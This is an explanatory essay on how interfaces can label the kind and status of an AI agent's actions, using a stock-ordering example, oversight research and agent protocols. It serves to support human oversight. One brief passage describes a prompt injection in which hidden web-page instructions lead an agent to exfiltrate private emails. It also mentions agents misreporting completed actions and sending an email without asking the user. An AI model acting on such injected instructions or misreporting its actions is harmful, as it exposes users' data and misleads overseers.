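# Showing users what kind of action an AI agent is performing and its status

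## Five kinds of agent action and what each asks of the person overseeing it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in several steps, calling other software to do so. It may search files, run calculations, fill in forms or send messages. Usually a person, the overseer, remains responsible for the result. The overseer watches the work, approves or corrects parts of it and checks the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as two activities, monitoring and intervening. Intervening depends on monitoring because overseers can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed.

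What an overseer notices depends a good deal on the interface, because an agent can report a figure in the same fluent prose whether it copied the figure from a document, guessed it or computed it. Action labels and status indicators can separate these cases on the screen. An action label is text or a symbol that shows what kind of thing the agent is doing or has produced. A status indicator shows where an action stands, for instance proposed, running or failed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists questions that such displays should answer, including what the agent is doing now, which tools it used with which inputs, and whether the user can undo the result. Which questions matter depends on the action, as an invented example helps to show.

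Suppose a company uses an agent to plan its stock of a product that costs $60 a unit. The agent does five things. It summarises the sales team's notes. It estimates next month's demand at 1,200 units. It runs the company's tested ordering program, which adds a safety stock of 150 units to the expected demand, subtracts the 450 units already in stock, and returns an order of 900. It proposes replacing the planner's forecast with its estimate. Finally, it asks the planner to approve the purchase of 900 units for $54,000. The agent might report all of this to the planner in one paragraph.

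The company is fictional, but the arrangement has real counterparts. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) describes a system that planners query in ordinary language. The system combines fixed workflows with open-ended exploration. In the paper's case study, it detects a poor forecast and produces a new one.

### Five actions, five checks

**The summary.** A summary can omit, distort or add. Suppose the notes record that a large customer *may* double its order if its new shop opens on time, and the agent writes that the customer is doubling its order. The planner can catch this only by comparing the summary with the notes, because the sentence reads well on its own. Links from each sentence to the note behind it are therefore more useful to the planner than better prose. Additions matter most when the agent later works from the summary. *When Do Summaries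 Become Instructions?* (2026) studies a case of this, in which rules the record doesn't support appear in the summaries that agents write for their own later use when their working memory is nearly full.

**The estimate.** No document contains the number 1,200, so the planner has nothing to compare it with and has to ask what it is based on: which months of sales, what assumption about the large customer, and how wide a range. An estimate shown as a bare number looks like a fact the agent looked up. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* argues that when software estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote, a figure like 87% appears precise and authoritative even to people who know the tool is fallible. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), some participants failed to notice that a ticket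 price was the agent's own guess.

A **validated tool** is a program that someone has tested for a stated use, and that the agent calls instead of producing the answer itself. The planner has little reason to redo the ordering program's arithmetic, but she should check that the agent entered the right product, the current stock count, and single units rather than cartons. She should also check whether the company tested the program for this use, since one that works for steady sellers may do badly with a product launched last month.

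Agents often present a tool's result inside other output, such as a summary. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes an agent that passes a mathematical model to a solver and summarises the solution for the decision-maker. The decision-maker then needs to check the summary against the solver's output and also check the solver's inputs, so a single label reading "solver" would cover only half of what needs checking.

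In a **proposed override**, the agent suggests setting aside a rule, a plan, another system's output or a person's earlier decision. The planner should ask exactly what would be discarded. Her forecast may contain knowledge that no database holds, perhaps from a phone call in which the large customer mentioned that its shop would open late. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on this kind of missing knowledge in a transport-planning task. The agent has standing records, such as addresses, distances and vehicle capacities, but must ask a human operator for a few facts about the day, such as one vehicle having to be back at the depot by ten. An agent that replaced the operator's plan using the records alone could discard those facts without knowing they existed.

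Overrides can still be useful. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) found that agents built on the best models outperformed human teams running the same system. Well-configured agents cut total costs by up to 80%, although agents without further adaptation remained unreliable. A planner who refuses every override will lose some good forecasts. She needs to see both forecasts, the reasons for each, and what would change if she switched. *Semantic Commit* (2025), a study of how people revise the standing instructions that an AI system keeps in memory, argues for showing users what a change would affect before they decide whether to make it. Many programming agents make their changes first and present them for review afterwards.

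In a **commitment request**, the agent asks a person to approve something binding or hard to undo. Every earlier mistake in the example could be corrected for free, but after approval, correction depends on the supplier. So the planner should ask whether she can cancel, until when and at what cost. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) sketches a purchasing agent that reorders routine supplies without review but stops when a supplier proposes a multi-year exclusive contract. A director then sees the terms, the evidence behind them and the rule that triggered the review, and can approve, reject or modify the contract. An "Approve" button beside "900 units, $54,000" gives the planner much less information and fewer choices.

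There is some evidence that people treat the last kind of action differently. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. When the agent compared internship offers, trust averaged 3.95 and the wish for approval 2.50. When it emailed a professor, trust averaged 3.10 and the wish for approval 4.65. Most students thought the email itself was adequate or good, but they objected that the agent had sent it without showing it to them.

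High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. Checking which version of an assignment to submit, which the researchers had designed as the highest-stakes task, scored 3.80 and 2.40, much like the harmless tasks. The email differed from the other tasks in several ways (it couldn't be unsent, another person would read it, and the student's reputation was involved), and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the study can't show which property mattered. It still decently supports the researchers' recommendation that interfaces should visibly separate "here is my analysis" from "I am now executing this action". The study did not test the finer distinctions between a summary, an estimate and a tool result. Those rest on the argument that the three fail in different ways, and a check that catches one failure will miss the others.

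### A correct calculation from a wrong estimate

"Validated tool" is the most reassuring of the five labels, but it can mislead even when it is true. Suppose true demand is 1,000 units, not 1,200. The right order is then 1,000 + 150 − 450 = 700 units. The program returned 900, which was correct for its input, so the firm buys 200 units too many, at a cost of $12,000. The program adds expected demand to the safety stock, so every unit of overestimated demand becomes a unit of surplus, and testing the program more thoroughly would not have reduced the loss.

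*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem confidence laundering. One component passes an uncertain decision to the next in a well-formed package, such as a complete tool call or a filled-in field, and the next component treats the decision as more reliable than it is. The paper describes the mechanism as a many-to-one mapping. An agent with strong grounds for 1,200 and an agent for which 1,000 was nearly as likely both send 1,200 to the ordering program and get back 900, so nobody looking at the 900 can tell which agent it came from.

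In their experiments, language models that received another component's output were less overconfident when they also received a signal of its uncertainty. This evidence is about models, not people, and their preferred remedy, passing along part of a model's internal state, would not help a planner looking at a screen. For a planner, the label on a result should instead state the status of its inputs, for example: "900 units, calculated by the ordering program from *estimated* demand of 1,200 (unchecked), safety stock of 150 (company rule) and 450 in stock (today's count)." It would also help to add that the order falls to 700 if demand is 1,000.

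The 900 in the example also depends on the override, because the program ran on the agent's estimate. If the planner approves the purchase first, she in effect gives up her own forecast, even if she never looked at the proposal to replace it. The commitment request should therefore show that it depends on both an unchecked estimate and an override she hasn't accepted yet.

### Where an action stands

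An action's kind is separate from its status. A purchase is a purchase whether the agent has only suggested it or the supplier has shipped the goods, but what the planner can still do about it changes as it progresses. For software that people talk to, *Voice Agents* (2026) distinguishes choosing a tool from running it, and a pause in someone's speech from a decision to act on what they said. A person who says "order nine hundred" and pauses may be about to add "no, wait". The paper calls the point where a provisional interpretation becomes one that later steps depend on the "commitment boundary".

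For the stock order, the planner needs to be able to tell apart at least these:

- *Proposed.* The agent has suggested the order and nothing has happened.
- *Waiting for the user.* Work has stopped until she answers. If this looks like "running", the order may sit there all afternoon.
- *Approved but not carried out.* She can still change her mind, provided the system allows it. In the test set-up of *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, an approval can be withdrawn, and an action has authorisation only while its approval stands.
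- *Running.* The order is on its way to the supplier, and stopping it may leave it half finished.
- *Done.* The supplier has the order. An agent's report that something is done is weaker than confirmation from the system where it happened: one participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues believed a log that had three items going into a shopping cart, when the cart held two.
- *Failed.* The agent tried and the order did not go through.
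- *Rejected or blocked.* The planner refused, or company policy forbids the action. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a software-development platform, keeps these two apart. After a user's rejection the agent may try another approach or stop, so a refusal is not always the end of the matter. If policy bars the tool, the agent gets an error that the tool is unavailable.

*Unchecked* belongs on the list too, but it can apply alongside a stage such as "done". A demand estimate can be finished but unchecked, and so can an order that the supplier has already accepted. An interface with room for only one status will tend to show "done" and drop "unchecked", even though "unchecked" is the more important one to show.

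### How to describe good and bad oversight

Labels and indicators are useful only if they change what overseers do, and research on that question has its own vocabulary.

*Trust calibration* is how well a person's trust in a system matches the system's reliability, case by case. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe functional specificity, meaning trust that differs between the parts of a system. A planner with high functional specificity relies on the ordering program but doubts the demand estimate, rather than having one general impression of the agent. Labels by kind of action are an attempt to make these distinctions possible.

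*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from earlier research that covers two kinds of error: missing a problem because the system failed to flag it (omission) and following the system's wrong advice (commission). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had planted wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these figures don't carry over directly to clinics.

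The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must be provided to users in a form that lets overseers remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the systems. That awareness may not help much, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is one reason to address it through the display instead.

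*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The planner has it if she knows that an order is waiting for her, that it is based on an unchecked estimate, and that it will go to the supplier as soon as she clicks.

A *correct rejection* means turning down an output that is wrong, such as the order for 900 units when demand is 1,000. Counting only correct rejections is a poor test because a planner who refused every order would score perfectly but leave the warehouse empty. Researchers therefore distinguish *sensitivity*, which is how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones, from *response bias*, which is how inclined the person is to accept outputs whether they are right or wrong.

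Suppose the planner reviews 100 proposed orders, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She accepts 72 of the right ones and catches 10 of the wrong ones. After the company adds a warning label, she catches 15 wrong orders in a similar batch but accepts only 56 of the right ones. She has become more reluctant to accept orders of either kind, and her ability to tell them apart has barely changed.

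The reverse shift, towards saying yes, can occur without a change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with an AI recommendation and some without. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present.

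Response bias is easy to misread across studies because its meaning depends on what the person is supposed to detect. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), it is a tendency to accept or reject the AI's advice, as in the planner's case. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), the person looks for the system's errors, so bias is a tendency to report errors, and the same cautious planner would score at the opposite end of the scale. A neutral bias is not always best. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt them when it is less accurate.

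The evidence on whether labels and status displays help comes from theory, published designs, aviation accident reports, simulator studies, controlled experiments, agents' logs and records of everyday use. These sources are useful for different things. An accident report can show that a crew misread a display, but not how often crews read it correctly. An experiment can isolate the effect of one label, though usually on a task in which the participants have no stake. Logs record what an agent did, not what its overseer understood. Everyday use has real stakes, but there is seldom a known correct answer to compare people's judgments with.

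## Theories of what an interface should disclose

Four theories that predate today's language-model agents bear on what a label should contain. Each began with a different problem: which parts of a job to automate, what a soldier working with a robot needs to see, why people trust machines too much or too little, and what people do when they speak. They lead to quite different labels when applied to the stock planner's screen.

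### Stages, levels and transparency

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) aims to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides automation into four types, based on the steps a person takes to handle a task: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Each type has levels, which for decisions and actions run from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the machine acts and ignores the person. At level 5, the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

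A label built on this scheme would name the stage and the level. Neighbouring levels can differ greatly in effect. If the planner is at lunch, an order at level 5 isn't sent, while the same order at level 6 goes to the supplier when her time to veto it runs out. The stage affects how she can learn what to expect from the agent. Lee and See point out that people can observe automation that gathers information without relying on it, but can observe automation that carries out actions only by letting it act. The planner can compare a dozen summaries with the sales notes before she trusts one, but she has to let the agent place some orders to find out how well it does so.

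The scheme reveals little about the quality of a claim, since it classes both a careful forecast and a wild guess as information analysis. There is also some doubt about how well it describes the way people work. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with another researcher that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a model, developed for the US Army, that divides what a display should show about an agent into three levels. The levels roughly follow the parts of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the likelihood of failure and the uncertainty of the prediction.

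For the purchase, level 1 might read "Proposes ordering 900 units". Level 2 would add that the agent expects sales of 1,200 and that 450 units are in stock. Level 3 would add the consequences: 150 units left at the end of the month if sales match the estimate, 350 left if demand is 1,000, and a shortage of 50 if demand is 1,400. Chen and colleagues think numerical probabilities confuse people and suggest considering ranges instead, though they admit that the literature on showing uncertainty is unclear.

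Their examples need very little text. In FLEX-IT, a prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles, a possible route appears as a dashed line, which turns solid once the operator confirms the plan. In another design, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive, and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. The operator can then see at a glance why the agent didn't choose the nearest vehicle.

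Chen and colleagues also list the case where an operator rightly overrides a wrong suggestion but replaces it with another wrong one. A simple count of accepted and rejected suggestions would miss this. If demand is 1,000 units, a planner is right to reject a suggestion to order 900, but she will still run short if she orders 500 instead. A warning label might prompt her to reject the suggestion without helping her find the right quantity.

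The three levels describe the agent and its plan, so some outputs have no obvious place in them. Uncertainty appears only at level 3, as part of projections about the future, so a demand forecast fits there but a guess at today's ticket price does not. The levels are also open to interpretation. *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* (Kaber, 2018) treats the suggested remedy for an alarm in a drone-control interface as level 3 information, whereas Chen and colleagues put proposed actions at level 1.

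### What trust rests on

Lee and See name three kinds of information a person needs for their trust in a system to match what it can do. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use. For the ordering program, a display could show how often its past orders left the shelves empty, the formula it uses, and which products the company tested it on.

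Lee and See do not think supplying this information is enough. People also trust by category, as when we trust engineers we have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. The label "validated tool" encourages the same kind of trust, since the planner relies on the category and may know nothing about the particular program. Lee and See warn that such trust can be fragile, especially when the situation is abnormal or the thing doesn't belong in the category. A yes-or-no badge also gives trust poor *resolution*, their term for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, because a program that is wrong once in a hundred runs might carry the same badge as one that is wrong once in ten.

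The appearance of information also affects how much users rely on it. In one reviewed study, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. In another experiment, researchers used brightness to show how reliable each source was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. Unlike the pictures, the brightness varied with reliability. A label that looks the same on good and bad results is more like the pictures, because it doesn't show users which results are reliable.

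Lee and See say less about what a system asks of the person, but one of their points is relevant to overrides. Operators tend to prefer manual control when they have high confidence in themselves and low trust in the automation. A planner deciding whether to give up her forecast is therefore weighing her confidence in herself against her trust in the agent, so an interface should show her own past forecasts beside the agent's track record.

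### What a message does

Speech-act theory began with the philosopher J. L. Austin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that language can do more than describe reality. Saying "I promise to come", for instance, makes a promise. John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) separates the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. For example, "nine hundred units" can be a report, a prediction or a request.

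Searle lists twelve ways in which such acts differ and treats three as the most important: the point of the act, the state of mind it expresses (such as belief or desire), and its *direction of fit*. He explains direction of fit with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, so the two lists end up the same. If both lists say bacon but the man actually bought pork chops, the detective can fix his mistake by changing his list. The shopper can't fix his that way, because his purchases were supposed to match his list.

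A label based on Searle's distinction would separate numbers that describe something from numbers that will make something happen. The stock example contains both. The agent can correct a wrong demand estimate by changing it from 1,200 to 1,000, but once the order for 900 has reached the supplier, editing the figure on the screen does not change the order.

Some acts, such as declaring war or calling a baseball runner out, also require a position in an institution. An agent can print "approved" for a purchase, but the purchase binds the company only if someone with the authority to approve it has done so or has delegated that authority.

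Engineers turned these ideas into a format for messages between programs. An early submission to the standards body FIPA, *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, already treats speech-act theory as the traditional basis for defining messages. FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was a non-profit association based in Geneva. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defines 22 message types, among them inform, request, propose, agree, refuse and failure. Each type has conditions for its use and an intended effect. When agent *i* informs agent *j* of a proposition φ, the definition is:

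- Condition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

In words, the sender believes φ and does not believe that the receiver already has a firm or uncertain view on it. The intended effect is that the receiver believes φ too. For a request, as defined in the earlier version by FIPA (2000), the sender must believe that the receiver is the one to perform the action and must not believe that the receiver already intends to do it. The intended effect is that the action gets done.

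These precise definitions separate meanings that on-screen buttons can blur. In FIPA's library, *cancel* means only that the sender no longer intends the receiver to perform an action. To stop the action, the sender has to make a separate request, and even then the receiver may carry on. A planner who presses "Cancel" probably expects the action to stop. *Accept-proposal* can carry a condition, such as accepting an offer to meet any time on Tuesday provided the meeting is at eleven. The planner might likewise want to approve the order provided the supplier takes returns, but a bare "Approve" button doesn't allow conditions.

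*Inform* is a weak basis for human oversight because it depends on what the sender believes, which the receiver can't inspect. A language model can attach "inform" to a guess as easily as to a quotation. The tag identifies the act, but the planner still has to check whether its conditions hold.

### The five actions in the four schemes

None of these authors had the five kinds of agent action in mind, so placing them takes some judgement.

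| Kind of action | Stage of automation | Transparency level | Basis of trust | Message type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Information analysis, partly acquisition | No clear place | Performance, process | Inform |
| Estimate | Information analysis | 3 if about the future, otherwise unclear | Performance, process | Inform |
| Validated tool | Depends on the tool | 2, and 3 for known limits | Performance, process, purpose | Inform |
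| Proposed override | Decision selection | 1, 2 and 3 | Performance, beside the person's own | Propose |
| Commitment request | Action implementation, awaiting approval | 1 and 3 | No clear place | Propose, or request if the person must act |

The message types don't distinguish between a summary, an estimate and a tool's result. An agent could state in the message that a number is a guess, but the message type would stay the same. The types also don't distinguish an override from a commitment. *ACL & Protocols* briefly defines *propose* as submitting a proposal to perform an action under certain preconditions, which covers both replacing a forecast and spending $54,000.

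The stages distinguish an override from a commitment but don't cover a tool's test history. Lee and See's account of trust covers that history best but covers commitments worst, because a planner can trust an agent completely and still need to know that her approval is binding.

None of the schemes includes whether the planner can undo a purchase. Chen and colleagues come closest when they recommend, separately from their three levels, interfaces that let people commit resources in steps and keep some freedom to adapt. With such an interface, the planner could order 700 units now and decide about the other 200 once the large customer's shop has opened.

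### Three questions behind one label

The awkward placements all arise because the five kinds do not divide actions by a single principle. Searle made the same complaint about Austin's five classes of speech acts, which he found overlapped a great deal as a result. Austin had listed the verb "describe" in two classes, for example. Searle also observed that someone making an announcement must also be stating something, ordering something and so on.

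"Validated tool" has the same peculiarity. It tells the planner how the agent obtained a result, and the result is always something else as well, such as a forecast or a recommended quantity. None of the four theories draws the distinction in quite this way, but the five kinds make more sense as partial answers to three questions:

- *What does the output claim?* A summary makes a claim about what the notes contain. An estimate makes a claim about the value of a quantity.
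- *How did the agent produce it?* Running a validated tool is one answer. Copying from a document and guessing are others.
- *What does it ask of the person?* Overrides and commitment requests both ask her for a decision, while many outputs ask for nothing.

An agent's claim, how it obtained the claim, and what it asks the user to do with it can vary separately. The agent could obtain a forecast of 1,200 by guessing or by running a tested forecasting program, and the claim would be the same but the check would differ. It could then present the 1,200 as background information or as a replacement for the planner's forecast, which would change only the request.

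The line "900 units, $54,000" implies that 900 units will cover next month's demand and leave the safety stock intact, but the ordering program based that quantity on an unchecked estimate. By approving the line, the planner would both spend the money and drop her own forecast. The label "Validated tool" would point her only to the program's inputs, and "Commitment request" would warn her only that she is about to commit money.

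Suppose her own forecast was 1,000. The program would then calculate an order of 700 units, costing $42,000. The same tested program produced both orders, so the label "validated tool" is true of both and can't help her choose. A more useful display would read, "Order 900 units ($54,000) based on the agent's unchecked estimate of 1,200, or 700 units ($42,000) based on your forecast of 1,000? The ordering program calculated both quantities."

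The three questions also overlap somewhat. The word "estimate" suggests how the agent got the number, since people seldom use it for something they have looked up. Searle notes that a person can estimate the height of a building without saying anything, so making an estimate and telling someone about it are different acts. An interface could show the difference by giving "demand next month: 1,200" as the claim and "the model's own estimate" as its origin.

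Not every output needs three labels. A summary that links to its source and needs no response from the user may need only one, and three labels on every line would be tiring to read. Designers could show only the unusual labels, but then a blank space would have to mean only that the agent needs no response, not that it failed to fill in the field.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ on whether more disclosure helps. Chen and colleagues expect transparent interfaces to improve decisions about when to accept an agent's suggestions, but they also expect more information to increase workload. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. They do not expect trust to rise, since information that reveals an unreliable agent should lower it. Lee and See's account adds the risk that detail will persuade people simply because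 it looks convincing.

Some results favor disclosure more than these cautions suggest. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reported that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Kaber measured lower workload with a more transparent interface, though that interface also did some of the operators' measuring for them.

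The theories also disagree about how many kinds of label a person needs. The stage model puts the most important boundaries between analysis, decision and action, and a meta-analysis of experiments on degrees of automation is relevant to that claim. FIPA's types put the main boundary between telling and asking. A summary and an estimate could share a label on either view. On Lee and See's view, they should have separate labels if the agent is good at one and poor at the other, because the planner should trust them differently. An experiment could test whether people given five labels catch more bad estimates than people given two, without rejecting more good ones.

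Another testable prediction is that if people trust the category "validated tool", the label should help with ordinary products, which the program handles well, and do harm with unusual ones. The harm should shrink if people also read what the company tested the program for.

Wording may also matter, since Lee and See cite research suggesting that people may comply with commands in a way they wouldn't with information. For example, "Replace your forecast with 1,200" and "The agent's estimate is 200 higher than your forecast" are based on the same evidence. If the command leads planners to accept more overrides, good and bad alike, it has changed only their response bias, meaning their overall tendency to accept.

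Theory alone can't settle these disagreements, because it identifies opposing effects but not their size. An explanation of the 1,200 could help the planner catch a bad estimate, or it could look so thorough that she stops checking.

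## How agent software records and displays actions and status

An interface can label only what the software behind it has recorded, and several parties write that record. Suppose the planner's agent is ready to order the 900 units. The model produces only text, so it can't contact the supplier itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, and the runtime, the software around the model, carries it out.

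Many agents make such requests through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. Its current version came out on 28 July 2026, when its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### From a request to a line on the screen

Before the agent orders anything, the runtime asks the supplier's server which tools it offers. In the Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name and a list of the inputs it needs, and may also have a readable title, an icon and hints about its behaviour. The tool's maker writes all of these in advance, so they are the same whether the agent orders 9 units or 900.

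The model then chooses a tool and fills in the product and quantity. It may add a sentence for the planner, such as "Ordering enough stock for next month".

Next, the runtime checks whether the company's settings allow the call, block it, or require the planner's approval. The specification recommends that applications ask for confirmation, show clearly when a tool runs, and display its inputs before sending them. It doesn't require any particular interface, so one product might show the quantity and price while another shows only a spinning icon.

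If the call goes ahead, the server can return a result, an error or a question. Some errors concern the request, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Others come from the tool, for example when the delivery date is in the past. The runtime should pass the tool's errors back to the model so it can correct the call and try again. A planner who sees only the last attempt won't know that earlier ones failed.

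Asking the user a question is useful before an action that commits them to something. A manager at Supabase, a database company, says in the July announcement that its tools will be able to confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it. The server, not the model, writes the question, and it receives the user's answer as "accept", "decline" or "cancel". In *v2026_07_28*, part of the Model Context Protocol's software kit for Python, "cancel" means that the user dismissed the question without choosing.

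Finally, the interface displays a line such as "Place purchase order · 900 units · completed". The line combines an action name written by the tool's maker, a quantity supplied by the model and a status supplied by the runtime, though it reads as one statement. The runtime is a good source for the status because it sent the call and received the reply, but it mostly relays what the server reported and has no record of whether anyone has packed the goods. The model, by contrast, can write "I've placed the order" without having made the call.

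The runtime can also check that a result has the specified format. This check would catch a forecasting tool that returned a word instead of a number, but not one that returned 12,000 when the correct forecast was 1,200.

### Hints about what a tool does

In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain its four main hints, which it calls annotations:

- *Read-only:* the tool changes nothing. The default is no.
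- *Destructive:* the tool's changes may delete or overwrite something instead of only adding to it. The default is yes.
- *Idempotent:* repeating a call with the same inputs is safe. The default is no.
- *Open-world:* the tool deals with outside systems or people. The default is yes.

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so an application should treat a tool with no hints as risky on all four counts.

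The hints fit the stock order badly. The ordering tool is open-world and isn't read-only. It isn't idempotent, since a second call would buy another 900 units. But its maker could truthfully mark it as non-destructive, because a new order adds a record and overwrites nothing. That hint covers changes to data, not the spending of company money, which the planner needs to know about. An application that asked for confirmation only before destructive actions would therefore spend the $54,000 without asking.

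A server's hint can also be false, as when it describes a tool as read-only but the tool deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use information it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by defining all such information as hints, which applications must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The warning in the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* covers even the tool's title. According to the March post, most applications in practice trust any server the user has installed.

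Even accurate hints can miss risks that arise from combining tools, because each hint describes only one tool. A tool for searching email is fairly harmless alone. But if the agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker can hide instructions in a page that lead the agent to find private emails and send them out.

Few users currently see the hints. The maintainers knew of no application that displayed them in approval prompts. The closest widely used feature was a read-only mode from GitHub, a code-sharing platform. About 17% of its users had turned the mode on. A working group of the Model Context Protocol is considering annotating a tool's results as well as the tool itself. Annotating results would help with estimates, since one tool's results can vary in reliability.

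### Kinds and statuses

The Agent Client Protocol connects programming agents to code editors. Zed, the editor company that introduced it, lists GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI among the compatible agents on its page *Agent Client Protocol*. In this protocol, "agent" means the whole program, including its runtime. The agent reports each tool call to the editor with a title, a kind and a status.

*Tool Calls*, from the version 2 draft of the Agent Client Protocol, defines nine kinds of tool call: read, edit, delete, move, search, execute, think, fetch and other. CrystalDoc.info's *enum ACP::Protocol::ToolKind*, which documents an independent software library, has a tenth for switching the session's mode. The version 2 draft came out on 20 July, and the proposals reached the preview stage on 20 November, according to the protocol's revision history (Agent Client Protocol, 2026).

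Version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol is unusually explicit that editors should present an action's title as text the agent wrote. Editors should describe the operation using its kind, the affected files and the content, and show commands in full. They shouldn't approve anything automatically based on the title alone. If the command changes after the user has approved it, the agent should ask again. For the planner, approval for 900 units wouldn't cover 1,200.

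A third standard, the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different makers hand tasks to one another. Version 0.3 has task states including submitted, working and completed, with separate states for waiting for information and waiting for someone to log in.

The table lists the three protocols' statuses next to what the planner needs to know. The Model Context Protocol's statuses come from *Tasks*, an extension for long-running jobs.

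| What the planner needs to know | Agent Client Protocol, version 2 | Model Context Protocol, *Tasks* | Agent2Agent, version 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is waiting for her | Pending | Input required | Input required, authentication required |
| It is running | In progress | Working | Working |
| It is done | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| It failed | Failed | Failed, or completed with an error | Failed |
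| It stopped early | Cancelled | Cancelled | Canceled |
| She refused it | No separate status | No separate status | No separate status |
| Nobody has checked it | None | None | None |

Similar status names can mean different things. In the Agent Client Protocol, "pending" covers both a call that is waiting for approval and one whose inputs the model is still writing. If an editor showed only the status, the planner wouldn't know whether the agent was waiting for her approval. In Agent2Agent, "rejected" means that the agent declined the task, not that the user did.

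The meaning of "completed" has changed. In *Tasks*, a job counts as "completed" if the tool returned an answer, even one that reports an error, and as "failed" only if the exchange of messages went wrong. An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol counted the tool's errors as failures. If a developer updated the software without changing the icons, an order that the supplier had rejected might show a green tick instead of a red cross.

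Much as in FIPA's message library, a request to cancel may not stop the work. The server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the job, so an interface should show "cancellation requested" until the server confirms that the work has stopped.

### What the categories leave out

None of these categories matches the five kinds of action well. When the agent summarises the sales notes, the editor can show that it read a file, but the summary has no label because the model writes it as ordinary text, without a tool call. Similarly, "think" can mark the step that produced the estimate of 1,200 as reasoning, but it doesn't mark the number as a guess.

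The company's tested ordering program and a script the agent wrote a minute earlier would both appear as "execute". Neither protocol has a standard field for what a tool has been tested for. Replacing the planner's forecast and correcting a typo in it would probably both appear as "edit". The label describes what happens to the file but doesn't show whose decision the agent would override.

Commitment requests are the best supported, since both protocols let software stop and ask the user. The Agent Client Protocol's examples of permission requests include editing a file and running a test suite, and a $54,000 purchase would use the same form. An agent could use the form's title and description to state the price and the cancellation deadline, but it isn't required to.

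Of the three questions from the previous section, the protocols partly cover how the agent produced something and what it asks of the person, but they record almost nothing about what an output claims. This is understandable, because their designers were trying to make programs work together, and a program can pass on a number without a label marking it as a guess.

Developers could add the missing labels. Version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol allows custom kinds whose names begin with an underscore, so an agent could report an "_estimate", and editors that don't support that kind would fall back to a generic display. Assigning the label reliably is harder. If the model guesses a number without calling a tool, the runtime receives only text and would have to rely on the model to label the number as an estimate. The runtime could instead record that the number doesn't appear in any file or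 tool result from the session. This would sometimes flag a legitimate sum or a rounded figure, but it wouldn't rely on the model to report its own guesses.

### Three research interfaces

**Magentic-UI** is an open-source prototype that Microsoft Research released in 2025 for agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It first shows a plan, written as a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit before accepting. While the agent works, the user can follow the steps, see screenshots of its browser, pause it or take over the browser. It requests approval before actions that may be hard to undo. Developers mark some actions as always or never needing approval, and a language model classifies the rest. The absence of a request may therefore mean either that a fixed rule exempts the action or that the model classified it as harmless.

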